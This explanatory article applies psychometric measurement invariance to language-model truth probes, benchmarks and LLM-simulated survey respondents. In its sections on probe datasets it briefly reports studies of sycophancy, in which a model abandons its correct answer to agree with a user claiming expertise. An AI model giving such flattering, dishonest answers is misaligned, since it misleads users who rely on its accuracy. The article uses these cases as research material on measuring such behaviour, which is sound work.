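# Testing whether an abstract variable means the same thing across different task datasets

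## One variable read from many datasets

Measurement invariance means that a measure works the same way for every group it is applied to. Psychologists developed the idea to compare groups of people. If some questions in a vocabulary test are harder for people from one country than for people from another with equally large vocabularies, a gap between the countries' average scores may come from the questions. Researchers who study language models face the same problem with datasets instead of countries. They use many datasets to measure one high-level variable, an abstract quantity such as truthfulness, refusal or reasoning ability. For each dataset they need a mapping, a rule that turns the data into a value of that variable, and the rule may not keep the same meaning from one dataset to the next.

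Truth is a convenient example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a dataset of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", some true and some false. A dataset is a collection of inputs written to one recipe, each with a label. A companion dataset inserts the word "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed both to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers. For each token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) in a statement, every layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations. Poulis and colleagues recorded the activations at the full stop and trained a linear probe at each layer on 1,116 city statements. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. The weights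 define a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. The probe's AUROC on city statements it had not seen in training was close to 1 from the fourth layer onwards.

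The same probe will produce a score for any other text. Poulis and colleagues applied it to the negated city statements and to equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", and in each case counted agreement with the dataset's label as truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, extended the term to answers that a model gives to please its user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. When the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they recorded a sycophantic lie. Their probes were trained on kinds of statements other than the city statements, so no single probe has been tested on all these datasets, but in each case the researchers interpreted the probe's score as a measure of truth.

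The first test on another dataset, the negated statements, already casts doubt on calling the city probe a truth probe. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on these statements is near 0, so it ranks them almost exactly backwards. Marks and Tegmark had described a feature that would behave this way, the close association between a city and a country. Paris is associated with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that had picked up this association would look like a truth probe on the plain statements and like an inverted one on the negated statements. The reversal disappears in the middle layers.

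### The same step with interventions and test scores

A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, so researchers test what the model uses by changing the activations and watching the output. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input with the same part from another input. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the model on the same text with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved the activations, and copied them into the Chicago run, one token position and one layer at a time. Some of the copies made the model more likely to answer TRUE. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and its punctuation, where the model could have gathered information about the whole sentence, and Marks and Tegmark took this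 group to hold the statement's truth value.

That conclusion also depends on a mapping, usually called an alignment map, that specifies which part of the activations carries which variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network to show how much the choice of map matters. The network has two inputs and two hidden units, and it outputs "true" only when both inputs are true. If each hidden unit carried one input, then running the network on false and true, while copying into the first unit the value it takes when both inputs are true, should switch the output to "true". The output stays "false" because each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the pair of units by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, and all such swaps then have the predicted effect. The share of swaps whose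 output matches the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher who finds a good alignment map on city statements still has to check whether it holds for arithmetic.

Benchmark scores involve the same step, but without looking inside the model. The observed quantities are answers to test questions. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call an observed quantity like this an indicator and the unobserved quantity they infer from it a latent variable. (In the truth example, the probe's score is the indicator.) The rule for averaging the answers into a score is also a mapping. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) discuss the case of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average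 gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. They see no reason why law should be the better indicator of "general intelligence". The description of MMLU as a measure of general intelligence comes from the paper on a later version, MMLU-Pro. MMLU's creators had described it as a measure of knowledge acquired in training.

### Performance, sameness and target

Three questions about a mapping are easy to confuse: whether it performs well on each dataset, whether it is the same mapping on each, and whether it reads the intended variable. A mapping can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

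Probe performance is the easiest result to check and also to over-interpret. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. That is a fair test of whether anything carries over, but a probe could pass it while reading truth quite differently in the two datasets. Even a perfect AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within one dataset. Adding ten points to every score in the negated set, for example, would leave its AUROC unchanged.

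Separate probes can read a variable accurately from every dataset even if each uses a different mapping. Ying and colleagues trained a probe for each of their datasets, and each scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. But the probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A failure to transfer therefore shows that two particular directions differ, but doesn't rule out that the model also has a direction that works across the datasets.

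*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions under which an internal state of a model would count as belief-like. One of them, uniformity, is that the same decoding scheme should work across subjects. If a model stores truth along one line for every subject but reverses the direction for some of them, Herrmann and Levinstein count the reversed cases as a different scheme. Flipping the early-layer city probe would give nearly perfect results on negated statements, but it takes labels from the new dataset to know that a flip is needed, and the main attraction of a general truth probe is that it might work where nobody has labels. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall somewhere between the extremes.

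A mapping can be the same in every dataset and still track the wrong variable, if that variable agrees with the labels in all of them. Marks and Tegmark worried that a truth probe might be tracking how probable a text is. In their city statements, truth and the log probability that a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the text correlated at 0.85, so the two were hard to tell apart. In the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, which makes them a useful test because a probe that tracked probability would go wrong there. Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial statements still cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". Herrmann and Levinstein think this difficulty is built into the method, because researchers need well-settled facts for training and testing, and many properties coincide with truth on such facts.

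Sometimes a dataset's designer can remove the coincidence deliberately. The sycophancy data in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) draw on true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, including the cities. A professor asserts a belief, and the assistant's reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with something false. If every agreement were sycophantic, a probe could succeed by detecting agreement alone, so in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples the assistant agrees with a professor who is right. A probe that has learned only agreement will misclassify these examples.

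Datasets can also use the same name for different variables. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to the factual correctness of a statement and explicitly exclude deception and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly. Ying and colleagues wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, so their sycophancy data record whether the model kept its original answer. Correctness labels and honesty labels would be opposite for an honest mistake, and also for a correct answer given only to please. A probe that transfers badly between two such datasets may still be correctly measuring a variable that only one of them was built to capture.

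In psychometrics, Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) draw a related distinction in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* between the latent variable, a statistical quantity estimated from responses, and the construct, the theoretical idea it is meant to represent. Tests of invariance concern the latent variable, so conclusions about the construct need further argument.

### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance addresses the question of sameness. William Meredith gave it in his 1993 presidential address to the Psychometric Society, and credited it to Gideon Mellenbergh. In the notation of Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, X is the observation, W is the variable that it measures, and V records group membership. X is measurement invariant with respect to V if

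F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for all values of x, w and v. F is a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". In words: once the value of the variable is fixed, the distribution of the observations does not depend on the group.

For the city probe, X is the score, W is whether the statement is true, and V is the dataset it came from. If the measure is invariant, the scores of true statements should have the same distribution in the plain and negated datasets, with the same centre and spread, and the same should hold for false statements. Meredith proves that this is equivalent to X and V being independent given W. So if we know a statement is true, its score doesn't help us guess which dataset it came from.

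Meredith had groups of people in mind, such as the men and women whose results on twelve cognitive tests open the address. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, point out that the definition doesn't specify what kind of variable defines the groups, and they apply it to occasions in a single person's life. Treating datasets as groups extends it further but requires no change to the formula.

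Invented numbers help distinguish the definition from similar ideas. Suppose the probe scores true city statements around +2 and false ones around −2, always within one point, and half the statements are true. The table compares three possible second datasets, with the same spread of scores throughout.

| Dataset | True statements score about | False statements score about | AUROC | Average score | Invariant with cities? |
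|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, half true | +2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | (comparison) |
| Reversed, half true | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shifted, half true | +6 | +2 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Same scores, 90% true | +2 | −2 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |

The shifted dataset has a perfect AUROC but still violates the definition. A cut-off of zero, set on the city statements, would label every statement in the shifted dataset true. The reversed dataset has the same average score as the city dataset, so equal averages are not evidence of invariance. The last dataset has a higher average only because more of its statements are true, which a working measure should detect, so unequal averages are not evidence against invariance either.

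Invariance requires the link between the latent variable and the observation to stay the same across groups, but groups may differ in how much of the variable they have. Meredith's set-up allows for this by assuming that W and V are not independent. Wu and colleagues report general agreement that invariance does not require equal means or variances of the latent variable, and they note that explaining such differences is often the whole purpose of a study.

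Invariance is also always relative to a grouping. Meredith warns that a test that is invariant between the sexes may no longer be invariant once the analyst divides each sex by age. Similarly, a probe that behaves the same on plain and negated city statements might behave differently on short and long ones, and its success on the two city datasets would not show whether it works on arithmetic.

Arithmetic makes it harder to decide what W should be. The equation (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 is true, but a small model may fail to evaluate it correctly, and the probe may then give it a middling score. If W is correctness according to the label, as Poulis and colleagues define it, the probe doesn't meet the definition of invariance, because true equations get lower scores than true city statements. If W is the model's internal assessment of correctness, the probe may still be invariant. The model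 may just be less confident about arithmetic than about cities, and the definition allows the level of W to differ between datasets. Using the label makes invariance easy to check, since the value of W comes with the dataset. The internal assessment is closer to what most people want a truth probe to measure, but researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from several indicators at once. Psychologists have the same problem with almost everything they measure, and they have broken Meredith's condition into a series of weaker ones, configural, metric and scalar invariance, that they can test without observing the variable.

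## Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Configural, metric and scalar invariance are all restrictions on one equation, the factor model. For a member of group g, the equation is

x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε

*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a survey on immigration. People in Germany and the United States rate three opinions: that immigrants should be welcome, that they should get support on arrival, and that the country should encourage them to come. In the equation, x is the list of one person's three answers, which are the indicators. η (eta) is that person's attitude to immigration, the latent variable. Λ_g (capital lambda) lists the loadings, one for each question. A loading is the amount by which an answer changes when η rises by one unit. τ_g (tau) lists the intercepts, which are the expected answers in group g from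 someone whose η is zero. ε (epsilon) is the remainder, which averages zero and includes both random error and anything peculiar to a single question. The subscript g on τ and Λ means that the intercepts and loadings can differ between the two countries.

Analysts can't observe η, so they have to estimate the loadings and intercepts from the answers. Let α be the average of η in a group and ψ its variance. Under the model, the average answer to a question is τ + λα, where λ is the question's loading. The covariance between the answers to questions 1 and 2, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together, is λ₁λ₂ψ if their errors are unrelated. So if question 1's covariance with question 3 is twice question 2's, question 1's loading must be twice question 2's. The intercepts don't appear in the covariances, which is why Meredith stresses that testing them also requires modeling the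 averages.

Each level of invariance keeps the requirements of the level before and adds another. The last column follows Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | Added requirement | What researchers may compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same indicators belong to the same latent variables | No quantities, only the structure itself |
| Metric | Equal loadings (Λ) | Effects of a unit change, such as how much attitudes differ per year of age |
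| Scalar | Equal intercepts (τ) | Averages of the latent variable |
| Strict | Equal error variances (the spread of ε) | Nothing further about the latent variable |

### True and false statements as an example

Let η be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a probe's score be the only indicator. Since η is known from the labels, the analyst can estimate the loading and intercept without covariances. The loading is half the difference between the average scores of true and false statements, and the intercept is the midpoint of those averages.

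Suppose the score in dataset A equals η without error. The table shows some ways the score could behave in dataset B. Half the statements in B are true, and the researcher classifies a statement as true if its score is above 0.

| Score in B | True statements | False statements | Loading | Intercept | AUROC | Correct verdicts | Highest level shared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5η | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% | Configural |
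| −η | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Configural |
| η + 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | Metric |
| Unrelated to η | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | None |

AUROC exposes only the reversed and the unrelated scores. Counting correct verdicts also exposes the shift, but neither check would reveal the weaker loading.

### A different structure

Configural invariance fails if the score is unrelated to η in dataset B. For instance, the score might track sentence length, while true and false statements in dataset B are equally long. The score's loading on η is then zero, so it does not indicate truth in that dataset, and changing the threshold or scale cannot make it do so.

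Configural invariance can also fail when one variable splits into two. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* describes the configural test as checking whether both groups have the same number of factors (latent variables) and the same items on each. Suppose a researcher uses a second probe alongside the first. In dataset A, every speaker is honest and well informed, so a statement is correct exactly when the speaker believes it. Both probes score +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the researcher would reasonably conclude that they measure the same thing.

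In dataset B, half of the true statements and half of the false ones contradict what the speaker believes. There, the first probe tracks correctness and the second tracks belief. The correlation between them is 1 in dataset A and 0 in dataset B, so a single latent variable can no longer explain both probes.

A researcher who looked only at the average of the two scores could easily miss this. In dataset B, a true statement averages +1 if the speaker believes it and 0 otherwise, while a false one averages 0 if the speaker believes it and −1 otherwise. In a random pair of one true and one false statement, the true one scores higher three times in four, and the two tie at 0 the rest of the time. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it comes to 0.875. Although one of the two scores no longer measures truth, the average looks like a good truth probe that has lost a little accuracy on new data.

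Whether this counts as a failure of invariance depends on the researcher's starting model. A model with separate variables for correctness and belief would fit both datasets with the same loadings. The datasets would differ only in how strongly the two variables correlate, which invariance allows. But dataset A alone gives no reason to prefer the two-variable model, because correctness and belief always agree there.

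### Unequal loadings

When the score in dataset B is 0.5η, every verdict is right, but the scores are on a different scale from those in dataset A. Suppose the share of true statements in both datasets rises from 50% to 90%. The average of η then rises from 0 to 0.8, and the average score rises by 0.8 in A but only 0.4 in B, so the same change looks half as large in B. Unequal loadings can also hide a difference. If 70% of the statements in A and 90% of those in B are true, the average score is 0.4 in both.

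When scores contain error, as real scores do, a weaker loading does cause mistakes. With normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to both datasets, the threshold of 0 misclassifies about 2% of statements in A and 16% in B, and AUROC is nearly 1 in A but 0.92 in B.

The reversed score, −η, satisfies configural invariance because it still depends only on truth. It fails metric invariance, which requires equal loadings, because its loading is −1 instead of 1. Reversing the sign of the scores fully corrects this. A researcher without labels could detect the reversal if a second indicator kept its direction, but not if every indicator reversed at once, because multiplying all the loadings and η by −1 leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

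The size of the loadings is also undetermined when η is unobserved, because doubling every loading and halving η changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to choose a unit for η before any loading has a definite value. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, show how much can depend on this choice. They asked 540 students in Minnesota and 598 in Nanjing to rate how nervous, worried, jittery, tense and distressed they felt, and treated the five ratings as indicators of one variable, negative affect.

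In one version of the model they set the variance of negative affect to 1 in both groups. All five loadings then came out lower in Nanjing; the loading for "nervous", for example, was 0.54 there and 0.83 in Minnesota. In another version they set the loading for "nervous" to 1 in both groups and left the variances free. The two versions fit the data equally well, but the second gives a different picture:

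| Item | Loading in Minnesota | Loading in Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous (set to 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worried | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Jittery | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Tense | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Distressed | 1.10 | 1.57 |

Four of the items now look alike across the two places, and the variance of negative affect is 0.68 in Minnesota and 0.29 in Nanjing. On this reading, the Nanjing students differed less from one another in negative affect, and "distressed" is the only item that works differently. Forcing the variances to be equal pushes the difference in variance into the loadings. This reading assumes that "nervous" works the same way in both places, which makes it an anchor, an indicator that researchers use to put the groups on one scale. In the truth example, the labels put the datasets on one scale by setting η to +1 or −1 in each.

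Reise and colleagues then compared the groups using a model that let the item "distressed" differ between them. The Nanjing average was 0.38 Minnesota standard deviations lower. The gap in raw total scores, 11.3 against 9.6, is about 0.37 standard deviations of the Minnesota totals, so in this case the difference in how "distressed" functioned had little effect on the comparison of averages.

With equal loadings, researchers can compare what Leitgöb and colleagues call unstandardised associations, such as the change in attitude that goes with one more year of age. Halving every loading while keeping the old unit would halve such a slope but leave correlations unchanged, because they have no units. The study of supernatural beliefs requires metric invariance for comparing correlations too, on the grounds that groups with different loadings do not share an understanding of the construct. This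 argument seems more persuasive when one loading moves relative to the others, as "distressed" does, because the indicators then combine into a somewhat different quantity. When all the loadings shrink together, the quantity is the same in different units.

### Unequal intercepts

The score η + 1.5 has the right loading, so changes in it can be trusted. Raising the share of true statements in dataset B from 50% to 90% lifts the average score by 0.8, exactly as in dataset A. But its level is wrong. When half of dataset B's statements are true, its average score is 1.5, which is higher than dataset A's average would be if all its statements were true.

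The formula for the averages shows why. If the loadings are equal, the gap between the two datasets' average scores is

(τ_B − τ_A) + λ(α_B − α_A)

The researcher wants α_B − α_A, the difference in η. Under scalar invariance, the first bracket is zero, which leaves the difference in η multiplied by the loading. Without scalar invariance, a gap of 1.5 could come from the statements, the probe, or both.

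Meredith argues that bias in test items probably depends on latent variables unrelated to the test's purpose. For example, suppose the probe's score rises by 1.5 whenever a statement is formally worded, and that every statement in B is formal and none in A is. Because the wording is constant within each dataset, it doesn't affect either loading. It changes only the intercept, raising scores in B by 1.5 for true and false statements alike.

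In an example from Meredith's own data, the model explains twelve cognitive tests by three broad abilities, but men and women differed on some tests by more than these abilities could account for. One was a test of general information, where Meredith thinks the men in the sample almost certainly did better because they had more education. When Meredith required the three abilities to account for all differences between the sexes and kept the error variances equal, the model no longer fitted well.

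Scales in the same questionnaire can reach different levels of invariance. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compares autistic teenagers with teenagers from the general population. The depression and positive affect scales reached scalar invariance, so equal scores imply similar levels of each in both groups. The anger and psychological stress scales reached only metric invariance. The study advises against using these two scales to compare the groups' averages, but suggests they may be good enough as outcome measures among autistic teenagers. Research within one group doesn't strictly require any invariance between groups, but metric invariance means that a five-point drop in anger would represent the same amount of improvement in both.

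### Unequal errors

Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for it, because unequal error variances don't directly affect comparisons of the latent variable's averages or associations. Wu and colleagues, however, say strict invariance is necessary for comparing constructs at all.

The truth example suggests why both positions have supporters. If the score is η plus error in both datasets, with an error standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 1 in B, the loadings and intercepts match. Over many statements the errors cancel, so the averages are comparable. But a threshold of 0 misclassifies about 2% of the statements in A and 16% in B. Meredith discusses this kind of case for tests used to select employees or students. If the test is noisier for one group, equally qualified people have different chances of selection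 depending on their group, even though the test is right on average for both. Scalar invariance is therefore usually enough for comparing averages, but not for making decisions about individual people or statements. The definition of measurement invariance in Meredith's address is also stricter than scalar invariance, since it requires the same distribution of scores, including the same spread, at each value of the latent variable.

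These error rates and the AUROC of 0.92 are the same as for the weaker loading above, where the score was 0.5η and the standard deviation was 0.5 in both datasets. A researcher therefore cannot tell from higher error rates or a lower AUROC whether the probe responds less to truth or responds just as much amid more noise. The difference between the average scores of true and false statements distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 when the loading is 0.5 and 2 when the noise has grown.

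Unequal error variances are also hard to interpret. Since ε includes whatever is specific to one indicator, that specific part may vary more in one group than in another. Meredith shows that a factor model cannot distinguish such a natural difference from a bias in how the indicator works.

### The link to item response theory

The factor model suits scores that vary continuously. For questions with only right and wrong answers, psychometricians normally use item response theory (IRT), which predicts the chance that a person passes an item. In the two-parameter model the chance is

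P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the person's ability and plays the part of η. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Reise and colleagues use a version of this formula for ratings with five categories, and they describe a as the counterpart of the loading.

Multiplying out the bracket makes the connection exact:

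a(θ − b) = aθ − ab

The right-hand side has the same form as λη + τ, with the discrimination a as the loading and −ab as the intercept. The intercept therefore depends on discrimination as well as difficulty. For example, an item could have a difficulty of 1 in two groups but a discrimination of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing, a = 1 | Chance of passing, a = 2 |
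|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |

The two curves have the same difficulty but different intercepts, −1 and −2. Because the difficulty is the same, they cross at θ = 1, where the chance is 50%. They would cross at θ = 0 if their intercepts were equal instead. When discriminations are unequal, the curves can have the same difficulty and the same intercept only if the difficulty is 0.

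Leitgöb and colleagues match the intercept with difficulty, without the factor a. This works in the model they discuss because the loadings are the same in all groups, so a difference in intercepts is the difference in difficulty multiplied by −a. They connect this case with differential item functioning (DIF), the IRT term for an item that gives different results for groups of equal ability. DIF is uniform if only the intercept differs, and non-uniform if the loading differs.

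Researchers compare intercepts only after establishing equal loadings, because the zero point of the latent variable is a convention, and when loadings differ, the difference between intercepts depends on it. The earlier probe, which scores η in dataset A and 0.5η in dataset B, has an intercept of 0 in both. Suppose true statements are instead coded as t = 1 and false ones as t = 0, rather than as η = +1 and η = −1. Then η = 2t − 1, and the same scores are written as 2t − 1 in A and t − 0.5 in B, so the intercepts are −1 and −0.5. With the shifted score, η + 1.5, the loadings are equal and the intercepts differ by 1.5 under either coding.

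Errors also behave differently in pass/fail data. Meredith assumes that each answer depends on a hidden continuous score, and that the person passes if this score reaches a cut-off. If the hidden scores follow the factor model with normally distributed errors, the chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve very similar to the one above. The curve's steepness depends on the loading divided by the standard deviation of the error, so doubling that standard deviation reduces the steepness as much as halving the loading. According to Meredith, one set of curves therefore fits every group only if the hidden scores satisfy strict invariance. In pass/fail data alone, noisier responses in one group would look like lower discrimination.

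### Where the levels came from

Early factor analysts estimated a model for each group and then rotated the solutions, redefining the latent variables to make the loadings as similar as possible. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that this never tested whether the loadings were equal. In 1971 Karl Jöreskog published a method that fits the factor model to several groups at once and lets the analyst require any chosen parameters to be equal across groups. Requiring more parameters to be equal worsens the fit, and the analyst can check whether the fit is too much worse for the model to be credible. Jöreskog's method dealt with covariances, and Meredith credits Dag Sörbom with adding averages in 1974, which made it possible to test whether intercepts were equal.

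The terms configural, metric and scalar came into use later. Horn and McArdle (1992) distinguished configural from metric invariance in *A practical and theoretical guide to measurement invariance in aging research*. Meredith defined "strict" factorial invariance and "strong" factorial invariance, which most researchers now call scalar invariance. By 2000, organisational researchers ran these tests in varied enough ways that Vandenberg and Lance reviewed their practice and proposed a common sequence of tests.

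Older papers need careful reading because the same term can refer to different levels of invariance. Reise and colleagues, writing in the same year as Meredith, use "full measurement invariance" for equal loadings alone, which is only the metric level. "Weak invariance" is now a common synonym for metric invariance, but Meredith's "weak measurement invariance" is a much stronger condition, requiring observations at any given value of the latent variable to have the same average and spread in every group.

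## How invariance is tested

Researchers usually test the levels of invariance with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which grew out of Jöreskog's method. "Confirmatory" means the analyst decides in advance which indicators belong to which latent variables. A program then searches for the loadings, intercepts and other parameters that make the model's predicted averages and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones.

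The analyst starts with the configural model, in which each group has its own loadings, intercepts and error variances. The metric model sets the loadings equal across groups, and the scalar model also sets the intercepts equal. Some analysts then fit a strict model, which sets the error variances equal as well. In the scalar and strict models, the program also estimates the differences between the groups' averages on the latent variables.

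Each new requirement almost always worsens the fit a little, even if it is true, because two samples differ by chance. The analyst judges whether the fit has worsened by more than chance would explain, and normally stops at the first step where it has.

### Measures of fit

The oldest measure is the chi-square statistic, which Wu and colleagues write as

χ² = (N − 1) × F

N is the number of people, and F is the smallest discrepancy between model and data that the program could reach. If the model is correct, χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters the program estimates. Each equality requirement removes one free parameter and so adds one degree of freedom. If 19 such requirements are all true, adding them should raise χ² by about 19, and by more than 30.1 only one time in twenty.

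The formula also shows the test's main weakness, which is that, given enough data, it will reject invariance over differences too small to matter. Suppose that 19 requirements raise F by 0.05. With 331 people, χ² rises by 16.5, which is too little to reject the requirements. With 1,001 people, the same increase in F raises χ² by 50, and the analyst rejects them.

Many researchers therefore rely on indices that are less tied to sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the indicators are unrelated to one another:

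CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_b − df_b)

The subscript b marks the baseline. Since χ² − df is the misfit beyond what chance would produce, a CFI of .95 means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) divides the excess among the degrees of freedom and the people. For G groups it is

RMSEA = √( G(χ² − df) / (df × N) )

Common guidelines for a single model are a CFI of at least .90 or .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06 or .08.

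### Simulated men and women

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete sequence of invariance tests. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to impersonate a person of a given age and gender from the United Kingdom and fill in a questionnaire about competence with digital technology. Its 25 items measure six latent variables, such as skill at communicating and at solving problems. The researchers simulated 153 men and 178 women, averaged each simulated person's answers over three wordings of the prompt, and tested invariance between the genders. They report RMSEA only for the configural model, so the other RMSEA values in the table are calculated from the formula.

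| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.49 | 520 | .954 | .083 |
| Metric | 1151.36 | 539 | .953 | .083 |
| Scalar | 1423.97 | 558 | .932 | .097 |
| Strict | 1455.27 | 583 | .931 | .095 |

Equating the loadings adds 19 constraints, raises χ² by 37 and lowers CFI by .001. Equating the intercepts adds another 19 constraints but raises χ² by 273 and lowers CFI by .021.

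The scalar model lets men and women have different averages on all six latent variables. If the simulated women differed only in rating themselves lower on some of these skills, the model could reproduce that by lowering their averages. The fit still drops, which means that one gender rates some items higher or lower than the latent variables predict. A gap between the simulated men's and women's average scores could therefore come partly from those items.

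Cipriani and colleagues adopted the rule that a level of invariance holds only if CFI falls by no more than .010 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015. The scalar step fails the CFI criterion and narrowly meets the RMSEA criterion, with a rise of about .014. The small change in fit at the strict step isn't evidence for scalar invariance, because the strict model keeps the equal intercepts that worsened the fit at the scalar step. Cipriani and colleagues describe the evidence for scalar invariance as limited but still count their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported.

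Results varied widely across their other questionnaires. On a new one about shame and guilt over using AI, the gender comparison gave CFIs of .993, .995, .994 and .996. CFI can rise when the analyst adds requirements because it takes degrees of freedom into account. Here, the metric step added six requirements but raised χ² by only 3.6. On a questionnaire about climate change, CFI started at .827, and a model that fits so badly before any parameters are set equal is a poor basis for the later steps. When Cipriani and colleagues compared real people with simulated ones on the digital technology questionnaire, CFI already fell by .016 at the metric step.

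Another reason for caution with all these figures is that the same language model produced every simulated person, and the variation among them comes from the prompts and from randomness in generating text. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that treating this variation as differences between individuals may be a mistake that undermines the usual statistical tests.

### Where the cutoffs came from

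The metric step in the table also fails the chi-square test, since 37 is more than 30.1. This comparison is approximate because the researchers rescaled χ² to allow for answers that are not normally distributed, and rescaled values need a correction before subtraction. But CFI barely drops at the same step, and the most common cutoff for too large a drop is .01.

That number comes from Cheung and Rensvold's *Evaluating Goodness-of-Fit Indexes for Testing Measurement Invariance* (2002). They simulated data from two groups and recorded how much 20 fit indices changed when they added equality requirements. They chose the cutoff so that it would rarely reject invariance when invariance was true, not for its ability to detect real differences. The target was a false alarm in 1% of samples, according to Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues (2018) in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement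 Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*.

Later simulations gave that ability more weight and produced stricter limits. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) used simulated data known to be non-invariant and recommended a limit of .002. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) found CFI and RMSEA about equally sensitive to differences in loadings, intercepts and error variances. Jorgensen and colleagues give Chen's limit for CFI as .005, while Cipriani and colleagues cite the same paper for .010.

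Jorgensen and colleagues tested the three limits on simulated groups with identical loadings and intercepts. A good test should give a false positive in about 5% of such samples.

| Source of the limit | Largest acceptable drop in CFI | People per group needed to keep false alarms near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Rensvold | .01 | About 200 |
| Chen | .005 | About 400 |
| Meade and colleagues | .002 | About 800 |

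In smaller groups, chance alone often lowers CFI by more than the .01 limit. In large groups, a fixed limit can miss real differences. Suppose two populations differ in a way that would lower CFI by .006 with unlimited data. In small samples the observed drop varies widely and will sometimes exceed .01, so the researcher sometimes notices the difference. In large samples the drop stays near .006, so the researcher misses the difference. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the .01 rule became less likely to detect small differences in loadings as the samples grew.

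So sample size still affects CFI, though less directly than it affects chi-square. *Fit Index Criteria For Multisample Analysis in SEM with Ordinal Data* (2025) also found an effect of sample size, for ratings like those in most questionnaires, but in the opposite direction. In small samples, mild violations often produced negligible changes in the indices, while in large samples even trivial violations changed them. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* concludes from a review of earlier simulations that the usual cutoffs do not carry over well to new settings.

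Jorgensen and colleagues propose replacing fixed limits with a permutation test. The researcher randomly shuffles the group labels, so that any remaining difference between the groups is due to chance, then refits both models and records the drop in CFI. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how large a drop chance can produce with this questionnaire and sample size. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled datasets show a drop as large as the real one, the researcher rejects invariance. In the simulations, this kept false alarms near 5% at every sample size. For the metric and scalar steps, it detected real differences about as well as the ordinary chi-square test, which also controlled false alarms at those steps.

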